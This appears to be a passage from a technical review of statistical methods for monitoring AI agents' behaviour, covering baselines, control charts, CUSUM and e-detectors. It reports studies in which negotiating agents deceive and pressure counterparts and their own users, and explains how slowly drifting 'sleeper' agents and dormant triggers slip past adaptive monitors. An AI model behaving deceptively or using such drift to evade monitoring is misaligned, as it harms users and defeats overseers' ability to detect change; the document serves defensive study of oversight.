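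Markets for agents handle new providers in other ways, none of which supplies a behavioural baseline. *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system that rates providers from payment records, leaves a new provider unrated until at least one related buyer has used it. In *AgentValve* (2026), a new provider gets its first link of trust by paying a non-refundable fee. The fee makes it costly to abandon one identity for another, but a dishonest agent can also pay it.

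Some rated agents have no more usable feedback than new ones. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on public blockchains. After feedback classed as invalid was excluded, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BSC and 86.8% on Base had none left.

Sellers may also have a reason to behave differently while they are unknown. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a simulation of online commerce, prompts each seller agent to say how it would treat the opening period, when buyers can't see its history. It can sell low-quality goods to raise money quickly or high-quality goods to build a reputation. A seller might therefore start honestly in order to build a reputation, and a baseline from that period would describe its behaviour while it has that incentive.

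### Behaviour in context

Even a long record can mislead if the circumstances change. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of a user's presence, which other agents usually can't observe. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games, such as selling a bicycle or agreeing a service contract, with eight recent models from four families. When the user was absent, the agent's instructions included the user's preferences. When the user was present, the agent had to ask for them over a private channel, could consult the user during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent to close the deal. A language model played the user.

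Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. Their opening offers were 0.30 standard deviations more demanding, and their rate of misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. This included misstating the other side's offers, proposing terms outside the scope of the negotiation, and inventing urgency, for example by threatening to turn to other buyers when there were none. In 14.3% of games, agents also misled or pressured their own users.

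More demanding offers might reflect what the user asked for, but the misconduct is harder to explain that way. It persisted when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", even though the gain in earnings then disappeared. Pan and colleagues found no correlation between misconduct and earnings, so an observer who tracked only prices would have missed the misconduct. A language model identified the misconduct, so the judge's errors discussed earlier apply here too.

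The effect of the user's presence also depends on the model and the game. In the service-contract game, the user's presence raised Claude Haiku 4.5's earnings by 37.9% and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 22.9%. In a game about dividing books, hats and balls, it made opening offers less demanding. Two purchasing agents in the same market could therefore react in opposite ways to the same event, which makes it hard to choose "similar agents" for a baseline.

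For a supplier, this means that the purchasing agent may appear to turn hostile when its owner has merely started to take an interest. Let $P(c)$ be the share of dealings in context $c$ and $r_c$ the rate of aggression in that context. The overall rate is

$$r = \sum_c P(c)\, r_c.$$

Suppose the agent is aggressive in 4% of dealings when its owner is away and 8% when its owner is present. If the owner is present a quarter of the time, the overall rate is 5%. If the owner then joins every negotiation, the overall rate rises to 8%, even though the agent behaves as before in each situation. The overall rate can also hide a real change. If the owner is present half the time, the overall rate is 6%. If the owner then leaves for good and the agent's rate without supervision rises from 4% to 6%, the overall rate stays at 6%, even though the agent is now aggressive 50% more often when its owner is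 away.

The observer can fix this by keeping a separate baseline for each context, much as *MI9* keeps one for each goal. This requires information that suppliers lack. According to Help Net Security, a security team may need to know what someone asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used, and how its action fitted the assignment. Separate baselines also require much more data. If the observer divides 200 dealings by whether the owner was present, whether the supplier was on time, and which of five kinds of goods was involved, each of the 20 contexts has an average of ten dealings. An agent with no aggressive dealings out of ten could still have a true rate as high as 26%.

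A change in behaviour can be explained by its context and still be unacceptable. If an agent makes false threats to a supplier only when its owner is present, the owner's presence helps explain the threats but does not make the supplier any better off. The formal definition should therefore address separately which changes to permit.

### Fixed and adaptive control charts

An agent that learns changes even in a stable context, so its baseline has to either move with it or stay behind. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, by Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, compares the two choices. A control chart is a tool from industrial quality control that plots a measurement over time between an upper and a lower limit. If $S^{(t)}$ is the measurement at step $t$, the chart raises an alarm when $S^{(t)}$ falls outside

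$$\hat{\mu}^{(t)} \pm k\,\hat{\sigma}^{(t)},$$

where $\hat{\mu}^{(t)}$ and $\hat{\sigma}^{(t)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the measurements in a reference window. A larger $k$ gives fewer false alarms and misses more changes. With fixed limits the window never moves. With adaptive limits it always consists of the latest $w$ steps.

Helm and colleagues tested both on five agents running gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent had a database of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers, and the answers to the other ten each had a 4% chance of changing at each step. An agent began with a fifth of the answers and received updates only for those, so it had to learn the rest from other agents. At each step it picked another agent at random, asked it five questions and stored any useful replies. Agents had to learn to do well, and those that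 didn't favour recent answers over old ones soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions.

To measure behaviour, Helm and colleagues placed the agents' answers on the kind of map that Bridgeford and Helm had developed, and summarised the group's position as a single number at each step. They set the fixed limits using steps 100 to 300. Although none of the agents was hostile, the number drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms. Adaptive limits with a window of 200 steps moved with the group, and the number stayed mostly within them.

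They then made one agent a "sleeper", which behaved normally until step 400 and then began giving a set phrase in place of true answers. The adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row when the agent changed quickly, but few when it changed gradually, because the limits moved along with it. The gradual change also did more lasting harm. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply after the quick change but partly recovered, whereas after the gradual one it declined and settled at a lower level.

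To find out how often this happens, Helm and colleagues ran 100 simulations each with no sleeper, a fast sleeper and a slow sleeper. Hundreds of runs with a language model would have cost too much, so they replaced the model with a simple rule. An honest agent gives the stored answer if it finds one and otherwise replies "I don't know". When it retrieves the sleeper's phrase, it repeats it 80% of the time, as the real models had. In a comparison, the rule and the model produced similar behaviour. The fast change caused a clear peak in alarms at $k = 2$, 3 and 5. The slow change was almost indistinguishable from no sleeper at $k = 5$.

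Slow change was sometimes detectable. Helm and colleagues also simulated groups of up to 100,000 agents. In one configuration, sleepers making up 0.1% of the group got their phrase into the databases of 57% of the other agents without raising the alarm rate. In another, with fewer questions, a single sleeper's phrase reached all the other agents. But in groups of 1,000 or more there, the chart raised 1.4 to 1.8 times as many alarms as in matching groups without a sleeper.

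The agents in this experiment learned facts, not ways of bargaining, so the results don't directly support a claim about purchasing agents. The chart followed the whole group, so it couldn't identify which agent had changed. Helm and colleagues also drew the map with data from the entire run, including later steps that a live monitor wouldn't have. A live version would have to build the map from a reference period and then keep it fixed, and an agent already hostile in that period could distort it.

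### How long a sudden change stays visible

A sudden change is the easier case for an adaptive chart, but only for a while. Helm and colleagues prove this in what they call the detection-window lemma. It assumes that normal measurements are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and that from step $t^*$ onward they come from the same distribution moved by a constant $\delta$. Then for every $t \geq t^* + w$,

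$$P(\text{alarm at step } t) = \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the ordinary false-alarm rate. By that time the current measurement and all $w$ measurements in the window have moved by the same amount, so subtracting the window's mean cancels the change. The chart treats the new behaviour exactly as it treated the old.

The alarm can fade well before the window fills. Once a fraction $p$ of the window comes from after the change, the current measurement exceeds the window's mean by about $(1-p)\,\delta$. Helm and colleagues treat the window's standard deviation as roughly constant in the meantime, but a window that mixes old and new values is more spread out. With an original standard deviation of $\sigma_0$, an average measurement after the change lies outside the limits only if

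$$(1-p)\,\delta > k\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + p(1-p)\,\delta^2}.$$

No jump, however large, can satisfy this condition once $p$ reaches $1/(1+k^2)$. With $k = 3$, that is a tenth of the window, or 20 steps out of 200. Random variation may still cause an alarm after that.

Suppose the purchasing agent has 40 dealings a week, and an observer compares each week's share of aggressive dealings with the previous ten weeks at $k = 3$. While the true rate is 5%, the upper limit is about 15%, so the first week at 40% sets off an alarm. The limit then rises to about 44% in the second week and about 58% in the third. Ten weeks after the change, the baseline is 40%. The lemma doesn't apply exactly, because the weekly shares also vary more at 40% than at 5%, but the baseline still adjusts to the jump. An observer who dismisses the first alarm as a fluke may therefore not get another.

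A longer window keeps the change visible for longer and gives more reliable limits. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the false-alarm rate at each check is

$$\alpha = P\!\left(|t_{w-1}| > k\sqrt{\tfrac{w}{w+1}}\right),$$

where $t_{w-1}$ follows Student's t-distribution with $w-1$ degrees of freedom. At $k = 3$, a window of 200 gives a rate of about 0.3%, while a window of ten gives about 1.9%. A registry that checked 1,000 unchanged agents separately would get about three false alarms per round with the long window and 19 with the short one. The drawback of a long window is that it takes longer to accept legitimate learning. An observer can also stop updating the baseline as soon as an alarm sounds, which prevents the new behaviour from becoming normal before anyone has investigated it.

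### The learning-security trade-off

Slow change is harder to catch because each window contains only a small part of it. Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough sleeper agents can shift the group's behaviour by any amount up to a ceiling while the alarm rate stays close to $\alpha$. They combine this with the failure of fixed limits in a theorem they call the learning-security trade-off. It concerns two properties of a monitor:

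- Adaptivity means that false alarms don't become more frequent when agents respond to genuine changes in their environment.
- Security means that the monitor detects hostile drift.

According to the theorem, adaptive limits have adaptivity but lack security. Fixed limits have security, but the probability that a legitimate shift larger than $k\sigma_0$ sets off an alarm approaches 1 as the reference period grows, so they lack adaptivity.

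The result on slow change needs strong assumptions. Normal measurements must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution without heavy tails. The shift in the group's behaviour must grow in proportion to the number of hostile acts, up to a limit, and its random part must shrink as the number of sleepers grows. The effect at each step must also become small when hostile acts are rare. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption fails both in practice and in their own simulation, where the agents visibly drift. They assume the other conditions rather than deriving them from how agents interact.

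The two labels also somewhat overstate how well each kind of limit works. The proof covers only the two failures, so the claim that adaptive limits tolerate legitimate change rests on a simulation in which agents learned gradually. If an owner installs a new model overnight, the resulting jump is legitimate, but adaptive limits would flag it as readily as a hostile one. Fixed limits can be slow to catch a moderate change. If the purchasing agent's rate doubled from 5% to 10%, its weekly share would exceed the 15% limit in only about one week in ten.

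Helm and colleagues go further and conjecture, without proof, that no monitoring procedure can have both properties against all adversaries. The argument is that any method that re-estimates its baseline from recent data will adapt to hostile change by the same mechanism as it adapts to learning. This also applies to CUSUM, a running total of evidence that the next section explains. If its reference comes from recent data, the evidence stops building up once the window has absorbed the change, but if the reference is fixed, legitimate drift builds up as well. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found an extreme case in agents that predict their surroundings with a learned model. CUSUM had a false-alarm rate above 95% on the prediction errors even without any drift, because those errors were already non-stationary.

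The argument doesn't cover a monitor that uses other evidence, such as a declaration or the agent's version records. *From Noise to Signal* gives an example from network security, where automated activity may become statistically normal for a user account but still be too regular and continuous for any human. That check wouldn't help with AI agents, which normally work that way, but a rule against inventing quotes would work however often the agent had broken it before.

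Older research on data streams had already met the same difficulty. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes valid drift from drift that an attacker injects, and points out that an attacker can act during a valid change, so that the detector has to adapt in two opposing directions at once. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) offers a more hopeful result. It studies a detector whose baseline is the centre of the data it has seen, and supposes that an attacker controls a fraction $\nu$ of that data. Even under the best possible attack, the expected displacement of the centre never exceeds

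$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

If $\nu$ is small, the attacker cannot move the baseline far even with unlimited time. An adaptive baseline can therefore be safe against an attacker with little influence over it, which limits how widely the conjecture could hold.

The result also suggests caution about using an agent's own history as its baseline. The bound is 19 times as high for an attacker who controls half of the data as for one who controls 5%, and it grows without limit as $\nu$ approaches 1. The purchasing agent produces all of the conduct in its own record, so the theorem gives no protection for a baseline built from that record. The agent would supply only 1% of the data in a pooled baseline of 100 similar agents with equal weights, but that baseline would be less specific to the agent, and several of the agents might change together.

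### Triggers that have not yet occurred

All of these baselines except the declaration come from observed conduct, and observed conduct may contain no trace of what an agent will do in a situation it hasn't met. Suppose two purchasing agents are identical except that one of them will turn aggressive when an order exceeds $100,000. If no order in the history $h$ has been that large, then

$$P(h \mid \text{ordinary agent}) = P(h \mid \text{agent with the trigger}).$$

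The history is equally probable under both explanations, so it can't distinguish between them, and a longer record of small orders doesn't help. If 1,000 dealings pass without an aggressive one, an observer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of aggressive dealings is below about 0.3% under similar conditions, but that limit doesn't apply to the first large order.

An attacker may have planted such a trigger, like the instruction about John Doe's meetings described earlier. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that such tampering may leave no detectable anomaly when it happens or when it takes effect weeks later. None of the benchmarks in the survey's 116 papers tests threats that build up across sessions or wait for a trigger. Chu classified the papers alone, but borderline judgements are less likely to change a finding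 of zero than an exact count.

But a trigger doesn't require tampering. For example, an agent may be honest only because it expects to need its reputation. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests for this by asking sellers whether they would sell low-quality goods if the market were about to close after the current round and their reputations would then disappear. The answers can reveal a disposition that a seller's record can't, though an agent may act differently in a real final round than it says it would.

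When a trigger occurs, the agent's behaviour may change suddenly enough for an adaptive chart to detect, but only after the first harmful act. If the trigger is rare, the chart may miss the change. One extra aggressive dealing in every 500 would raise the purchasing agent's rate of aggressive dealings from 5% to about 5.2%, so the observer would have to notice that aggression follows large orders.

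## Detecting the moment of change

Once an observer has a baseline, they must decide how much evidence of a departure from it should set off an alarm. The weekly chart described earlier judges each week separately, so it discards evidence from a week that ends just under the limit, and an agent that turns aggressive on a Monday goes unchecked for several days. Change-point detection updates the evidence after every interaction and carries it forward.

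Let $x_t$ be 1 if the purchasing agent's interaction $t$ is aggressive and 0 if it is cooperative. Up to interaction $\nu$ the labels follow a distribution $f_0$, and from the next one onward they follow $f_1$. Here $f_0$ gives an aggressive act a probability of 5% and $f_1$ gives it 40%. Nobody knows $\nu$, and the change may never come. A detector is a rule that looks at the labels so far and decides whether to raise the alarm now. If $N$ is the interaction at which it does so, two numbers describe how well it works:

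- The mean time between false alarms, $\mathbb{E}_\infty[N]$, is the average number of interactions before an alarm if no change ever happens.
- The detection delay, $N - \nu$, is the number of interactions between the change and the alarm.

Detecting a change sooner usually means raising more false alarms. An observer who raised the alarm at every aggressive act would catch the change after 2.5 interactions on average, but would also raise a false alarm every 20 interactions.

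The delay depends on when the change comes and on what happened just before it. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, turned the choice of detector into a problem of optimal stopping. His measure is the worst average delay,

$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\!\left[(N-\nu)^+ \mid x_1,\dots,x_\nu\right].$$

*Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) explains that Lorden's measure of delay assumes both the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable observations before it. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* uses a milder measure, which averages over the earlier observations, given that no alarm has yet sounded. Lorden's more pessimistic measure is reasonable for an agent that may choose when to change. With either measure, the observer sets the shortest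 acceptable time between false alarms and then looks for the rule with the smallest delay.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page proposed such a rule, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. It keeps a running total that starts at zero and follows

$$W_t = \max\!\left(0,\ W_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right).$$

The alarm sounds when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. The logarithm is positive if the latest label is more probable after the change than before it, and negative if it is less probable. In the example, an aggressive act adds $\log(0.40/0.05) = 2.08$ and a cooperative one adds $\log(0.60/0.95) = -0.46$.

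While the agent behaves normally, it loses 0.33 per interaction on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. A single aggressive act lifts it to 2.08, and five cooperative ones wipe that out. After the change, the average gain is

$$D = 0.40 \times 2.08 - 0.60 \times 0.46 = 0.556.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily observations from $f_1$ can be told apart from $f_0$.

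Suppose the observer wants at least 1,000 interactions between false alarms on average. A threshold of $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ guarantees this, as explained below. Three aggressive acts in a row bring the total to only 6.2, but a fourth brings it to 8.3 and raises the alarm. The four needn't be consecutive. If the agent is aggressive, cooperative twice, aggressive twice, cooperative once and then aggressive again, the total reaches 6.94 at the seventh interaction and raises the alarm.

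The average delay is about 12 interactions, roughly the threshold divided by the average gain, $6.9/0.556$. *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) states that CUSUM's worst average delay grows like this ratio when false alarms are rare. Two smaller effects nearly cancel here. The final aggressive act usually carries the total past the threshold, which makes the delay longer than the ratio suggests, while the floor at zero shortens the delay by preventing some of the total's falls. An inequality that Lorden proved in 1970, described in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, limits the first effect and implies that the average delay in this example can't exceed about 18.

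Lorden showed in 1971 that simple rules, including Page's CUSUM, have a worst-case delay that approaches the smallest possible as the required time between false alarms grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal even when that time is finite. No other rule with the same mean time between false alarms has a smaller worst-case average delay. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the distributions before and after the change are known, and an observer of an AI agent cannot be sure that either assumption holds.

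The table shows what the same detector does at other rates.

| True share of aggressive dealings | Average interactions before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 7,000 |
| 10% | about 450 |
| 20% | about 50 |
| 40% | about 12 |

At 5%, the time between false alarms is seven times the guaranteed minimum. An observer who trusts the 5% figure could lower the threshold to 5. False alarms would then be about 1,200 interactions apart, and the detection delay would fall to about nine interactions.

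If the agent's rate of aggressive acts rises from 5% to 10% for a harmless reason, such as an owner who has started to sit in on negotiations, false alarms come every 450 interactions. Above about 18%, aggressive acts add more to the CUSUM total than cooperative ones subtract, so the total rises on average and false alarms become routine. CUSUM cannot distinguish a harmless rise to 20% from a harmful one, so the 50 interactions in the table are the time to a false alarm if the rise is harmless and the detection delay if it is harmful. Re-estimating $f_0$ from recent behaviour would stop these false alarms, but it would also make a harmful change part of the baseline.

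A detector with a mean of 1,000 interactions before a false alarm would still have about a one-in-ten chance of raising one in the first 100, because the time to a false alarm roughly follows a geometric distribution.

### How likely is it that the agent has changed?

A supplier who prefers a probability to a running total can use the Bayesian method described in the tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). The observer assumes that the change has a fixed chance $\rho$ of happening at each interaction. After each label, Bayes' rule updates $p_t$, the probability that the change has already happened. An alarm raised when $p_t \geq 0.99$ has at most a 1% chance of coming before the change.

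Choosing $\rho$ is difficult. If agents of this kind turn aggressive once in 1,000 interactions, four aggressive acts after a long cooperative spell make the probability of a change about 92%. If they do so once in 100,000, the same four acts make it only about 10%. Nobody has good figures for how often deployed agents change like this, so the probability would mostly reflect a guess. CUSUM doesn't require that guess, but its alarm doesn't give the probability of a change.

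### Why a test that starts on the first day fails

Without its floor at zero, CUSUM would be an ordinary likelihood-ratio test that adds up all the evidence since the agent's first day. That test has an attractive guarantee, which is easiest to understand in terms of betting.

Suppose the observer bets one dollar against the claim that the agent is behaving normally. Each aggressive act multiplies the stake by $0.40/0.05 = 8$, and each cooperative act multiplies it by $0.60/0.95 = 0.63$. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is

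$$0.05 \times 8 + 0.95 \times 0.63 = 1,$$

so the game is fair and the observer can't expect to make money. The value of the stake is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing is wrong. A stake that starts at one dollar in a fair game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. An alarm at 20 to 1 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however long the monitoring lasts.

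But the bet loses money while the agent behaves well. The logarithm of the stake falls by 0.33 per interaction on average, so after 100 normal interactions it is near −33 and the stake is worth a few quadrillionths of a dollar. The logarithm must then rise by 36 to reach $\ln 20 = 3$, which takes about 65 interactions after the change at 0.556 per interaction. After 1,000 normal interactions, the delay is about 600 interactions. Detection is therefore slowest for agents with long cooperative records, which are the agents their peers rely on most.

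The remedy is to keep placing new bets. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, stake a fresh dollar at every interaction and add up the value of all the bets placed so far. With $L_t$ as the multiplier at interaction $t$, the sum follows

$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which predates the paper. Whenever the change comes, one of the dollars has only just been put in, so the agent's earlier good behaviour can't have reduced it.

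If the agent never changes, every bet is fair, so the expected total value of the bets when the alarm sounds is at most the expected number of dollars staked, $\mathbb{E}[M_N] \leq \mathbb{E}[N]$. The alarm sounds only when that total reaches 1,000 dollars, so $\mathbb{E}[M_N] \geq 1000$. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[N] \geq 1000$, which is the false-alarm guarantee. CUSUM follows only the most successful bet, which is never worth more than the sum of them all, so a threshold of 1,000 dollars works for CUSUM too. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is the 6.9 used above.

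The observer gives up the promise that a false alarm will probably never happen. Shin and colleagues show that an intermediate choice is possible, in which the observer stakes less and less on later starting points so that the stakes total one dollar. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5% again, but the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. With a stake of $1/(j(j+1))$ dollars at interaction $j$, the delay is about 30 interactions for a change after 1,000 interactions and about 55 for a change after a million. A supplier who dealt with the agent for a year might well accept that, but over an unlimited period the delay has no upper bound.

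### When the distributions are unknown

Shin and colleagues call a process an e-detector if $\mathbb{E}[M_N] \leq \mathbb{E}[N]$ under normal behaviour for every possible stopping rule. The proof above uses only this property, so it doesn't require knowing $f_0$ exactly. With the multipliers 8 and 0.63, the average multiplier is at most 1 as long as the chance of an aggressive act, given everything so far, never exceeds 5%. The chance can vary from day to day within that limit.

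This lets the observer allow for some harmless variation. If the agent's rate of aggressive acts may legitimately reach 10%, the observer can compare 40% with 10%, so that an aggressive act multiplies the stake by 4 and a cooperative one by 0.67. The guarantee of 1,000 interactions then covers every rate up to 10%, but the delay is about 22 interactions instead of 12.

The false-alarm guarantee also holds however the change comes about, even if, as Shin and colleagues suggest, an adversary watches the data and uses it to choose when to change and how to behave afterwards. Their limits on delay are less general because they assume that observations after the change are independent of earlier ones and follow a stable pattern. An adversary could violate both assumptions. For example, an agent could keep the total low by alternating bouts of aggression with long polite spells.

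The new behaviour, $f_1$, is usually harder to specify than the old. The purchasing agent might become aggressive in 10% of its dealings or in 80%, and a detector built for 40% may be a poor fit. The observer can run several e-detectors and average their values, because the average is also an e-detector. Taking the highest value instead would generally void the guarantee. Four equally weighted detectors, built for rates of 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, need at most four times as much evidence as the best of them alone. This adds at most 1.4 to the natural logarithm of the evidence required, or two to three interactions if the true rate is 40%.

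The benefit of averaging four detectors depends on how rare false alarms must be. If one false alarm per 1,000 interactions is acceptable, the single detector built for a rise to 40% also does reasonably well on smaller changes. Someone responsible for many agents might accept only one per million. The single detector would then take more than 15,000 interactions to notice a rise to 10%, while the average of four would take roughly 700. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the size of the gap between old and new behaviour.

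The method also extends beyond labels. If $s_t$ is any score between 0 and 1 whose normal average is at most $\mu_0$, the multiplier

$$L_t = 1 + \lambda\,(s_t - \mu_0), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1/\mu_0,$$

has an average of at most 1 under normal behaviour, whatever the shape of the score's distribution. With $\mu_0 = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 7.4$, it gives the 8 and 0.63 of the example. An observer could equally use a judge's rating of each message or a suspicion score computed from tool calls.

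Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, using the team's points minus its opponents' in each regular-season game from 2010–11 to 2017–18. They define poor form as an average difference of −1 or worse and good form as an average above 1, and assume only that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points. With a required mean of 1,000 games between false alarms, or over ten seasons, the detector raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. This single case with a well-known cause illustrates the method but doesn't test its error rates. The modelling problem is still similar to the one agents pose, because the scores vary from season to season, no standard distribution fits them well, and there is no clean stretch of history from which to simulate a threshold.

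### Behaviour that depends on the past

The example has so far treated dealings as independent, but one dispute can sour the next few. Suppose the purchasing agent is still aggressive in 5% of dealings overall, but 40% of aggressive dealings are followed by another. Four in a row then occur about once every 520 dealings, compared with about once every 170,000 if dealings were independent. CUSUM would raise a false alarm at least once every 520 dealings on average, even though the agent's overall rate is what the observer expects. The guarantee fails because the chance of aggression right after an aggressive dealing is 40%, far above the 5% limit.

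The solution is to compare each act with what the baseline predicts given the history, using $f_0(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ in place of $f_0(x_t)$. A second aggressive act in a row then adds no evidence of a change, since it is equally probable before and after one, and only new outbreaks count towards detection. If the agent changes to a steady 40% rate of aggression, the average gain per interaction falls from 0.556 to about 0.44 and the delay grows from 12 interactions to about 16. *Quickest Change Detection* reports a general theory for dependent data in which the delay still depends on the long-run average of these conditional log-ratios. However, the observer needs to know how aggression normally clusters, which takes more history to estimate than one overall rate.

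Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this conditional view for all monitoring of deployed language models. The article is an invited discussion for *The American Statistician* and contains no data or experiments. Xie records each interaction as

$$X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t),$$

the prompt or context, the model's response, and whatever feedback from a user, tool or environment follows. A score $Z_t$ summarises the property of interest, such as reliability or safety, and an alarm sounds when a statistic computed from the scores exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the distribution of $Z_t$ changes from $F_0$ to $F_1$. Xie argues that for language models the more relevant event may be a change in the distribution of $Z_t$ given the past, because earlier answers influence later prompts and users adapt to what they receive.

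For the purchasing agent, $P_t$ would be a supplier's message, $R_t$ the agent's reply and $U_t$ the supplier's reaction. One of the seven causes listed earlier is that suppliers become hostile and the agent merely responds in kind. A detector that uses only the agent's labels raises an alarm in this case. A conditional detector would not, because the distribution of replies given the suppliers' messages hasn't changed. But conditional detection requires an observer who can read both sides of the conversation.

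Xie also prefers scores built from the visible record to scores built from a model's internal state, which is specific to the model and often inaccessible. Xie adds that old calibration guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt after a real change, because the data behind them describe the system as it was before.

### Learning what to bet on

All these detectors need someone to decide beforehand what to measure. An observer who counts threats will miss an agent that starts to lie politely, and one who uses a very broad measure will be slow to notice any change. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the detector choose its measure as it goes along. This would normally invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, because a long enough search will find something that seems to have changed. In a betting game,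 the guarantee still holds provided the detector places each bet before the next observation arrives.

At each step the detector does the following:

1. It estimates from past observations when a change might have happened.
2. It labels the observations before that point "old" and the rest "new", and trains a classifier to tell them apart.
3. It applies the classifier to the next observation. The bet wins if that observation looks newer than the average item in a calibration set, a sample of observations from before any change.
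4. It adds up the bets by the Shiryaev–Roberts rule and raises the alarm when they reach the threshold.

If nothing has changed, the classifier has learned only noise, and its bets win and lose about equally. A calibration set is necessary because the true average under normal behaviour is unknown, but using one weakens the guarantee, which then holds only as the set becomes very large. In simulations with sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 items, the mean time between false alarms almost always met its target, except with the smallest set and the longest target, 10,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues chose a set of 30 items.

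The detectors represented the data in different ways. Some used embeddings. Another used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to suggest yes-or-no questions whose answers seemed to be changing. An "ensemble" averaged the embedding and question-based detectors. These were compared with fixed monitors, which tracked a single measure throughout, such as the distance from the centre of the calibration set.

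| Data | Change | Fastest detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambience rise from 52% to 88% | Questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI | A model update | Ensemble and embeddings |

In the restaurant reviews, the detector was soon using questions such as whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. It was then only slightly slower than a monitor given the true direction of the change. A fixed monitor whose direction came from a written description of the right topic was slow. On yellow bills, the same kind of monitor did about as well as the embeddings, so a written description can work, but it's hard to know in advance which one will.

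Of the four, the clinical notes are the closest to an AI agent that suddenly behaves differently. At the University of California, San Francisco, a vendor updated the model behind an AI scribe, which drafts notes of medical appointments, and disclosed only the date of the update. Zhou and colleagues built streams from rheumatology notes and the clinicians' corrections to them from the 60 days before and after the update. All the adaptive detectors flagged the update substantially sooner than the fixed ones. Detection was slower with the questions than with the embeddings here, probably because the update changed the notes in many ways at once, but the questions were more useful for identifying what had changed. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%, which matched the rheumatologists' impressions.

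The experiments don't show how well the method works after months of normal behaviour. In the review and bird streams, the change came after only 50 observations, and the detector spent the first 30 warming up without placing bets. Zhou and colleagues checked the rate of false alarms on unchanged reviews and photographs, but not on clinical notes or for the detectors that use a language model. They argue that the guarantee carries over to those detectors because the model only chooses features, using past observations. They ran those detectors only 30 times per setting because of the cost, a median of \$2.26 per stream of reviews and \$13.59 per stream of clinical notes.

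A calibration set of 30 may be too small for rare conduct. The purchasing agent is normally aggressive in 5% of dealings, so there is a 21% chance that 30 of them contain no aggression at all. In that case, if the classifier had learned to pick out aggressive acts, the detector would take the normal rate to be zero. It would then win its bet on every ordinary lapse and lose nothing in between. At the stake size that Zhou and colleagues used, a detector meant to run for 1,000 interactions would raise a false alarm after roughly 150. That stake is also cautious, so even with a perfect estimate of the normal rate, the detector would need nearly 50 interactions to detect the jump to 40%, compared with 12 for CUSUM. Zhou and colleagues say that adjusting the stake as the detector runs might speed it up.

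The method assumes that observations are independent and that normal behaviour doesn't change. An agent that learns breaks the second assumption from the start, and a detector that searches for any difference will quickly find harmless ones. The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same, like any other judge, but Zhou and colleagues warn that a provider may switch versions without notice.

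## Testing conduct against a stated policy or an equilibrium

The detectors described so far mostly define normal behaviour by what an agent did in the past. An observer can instead compare what the agent does with what it should do, as with the declarations discussed earlier.

The difficulty in testing an agent's conduct is deciding what the agent should do. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) develops tests for two possible standards. The equilibrium test checks whether agents act in their own interest, as game theory defines it. The compliance test checks whether an agent follows a policy specified in advance.

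### The equilibrium test

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can choose, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of actions. Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1. Players are in a Nash equilibrium if none of them could raise its expected payoff by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs.

Suppose that in round $t$ player $i$ chooses action $a_t$ and the others choose $b_t$. For each alternative action $a'$, the observer calculates

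$$X_t = u_i(a_t, b_t) - u_i(a', b_t),$$

which is the payoff the player received minus the payoff $a'$ would have brought against the same moves. In equilibrium, the average of $X_t$ is zero or more for every alternative. If it is negative, the player would have done better by always choosing $a'$.

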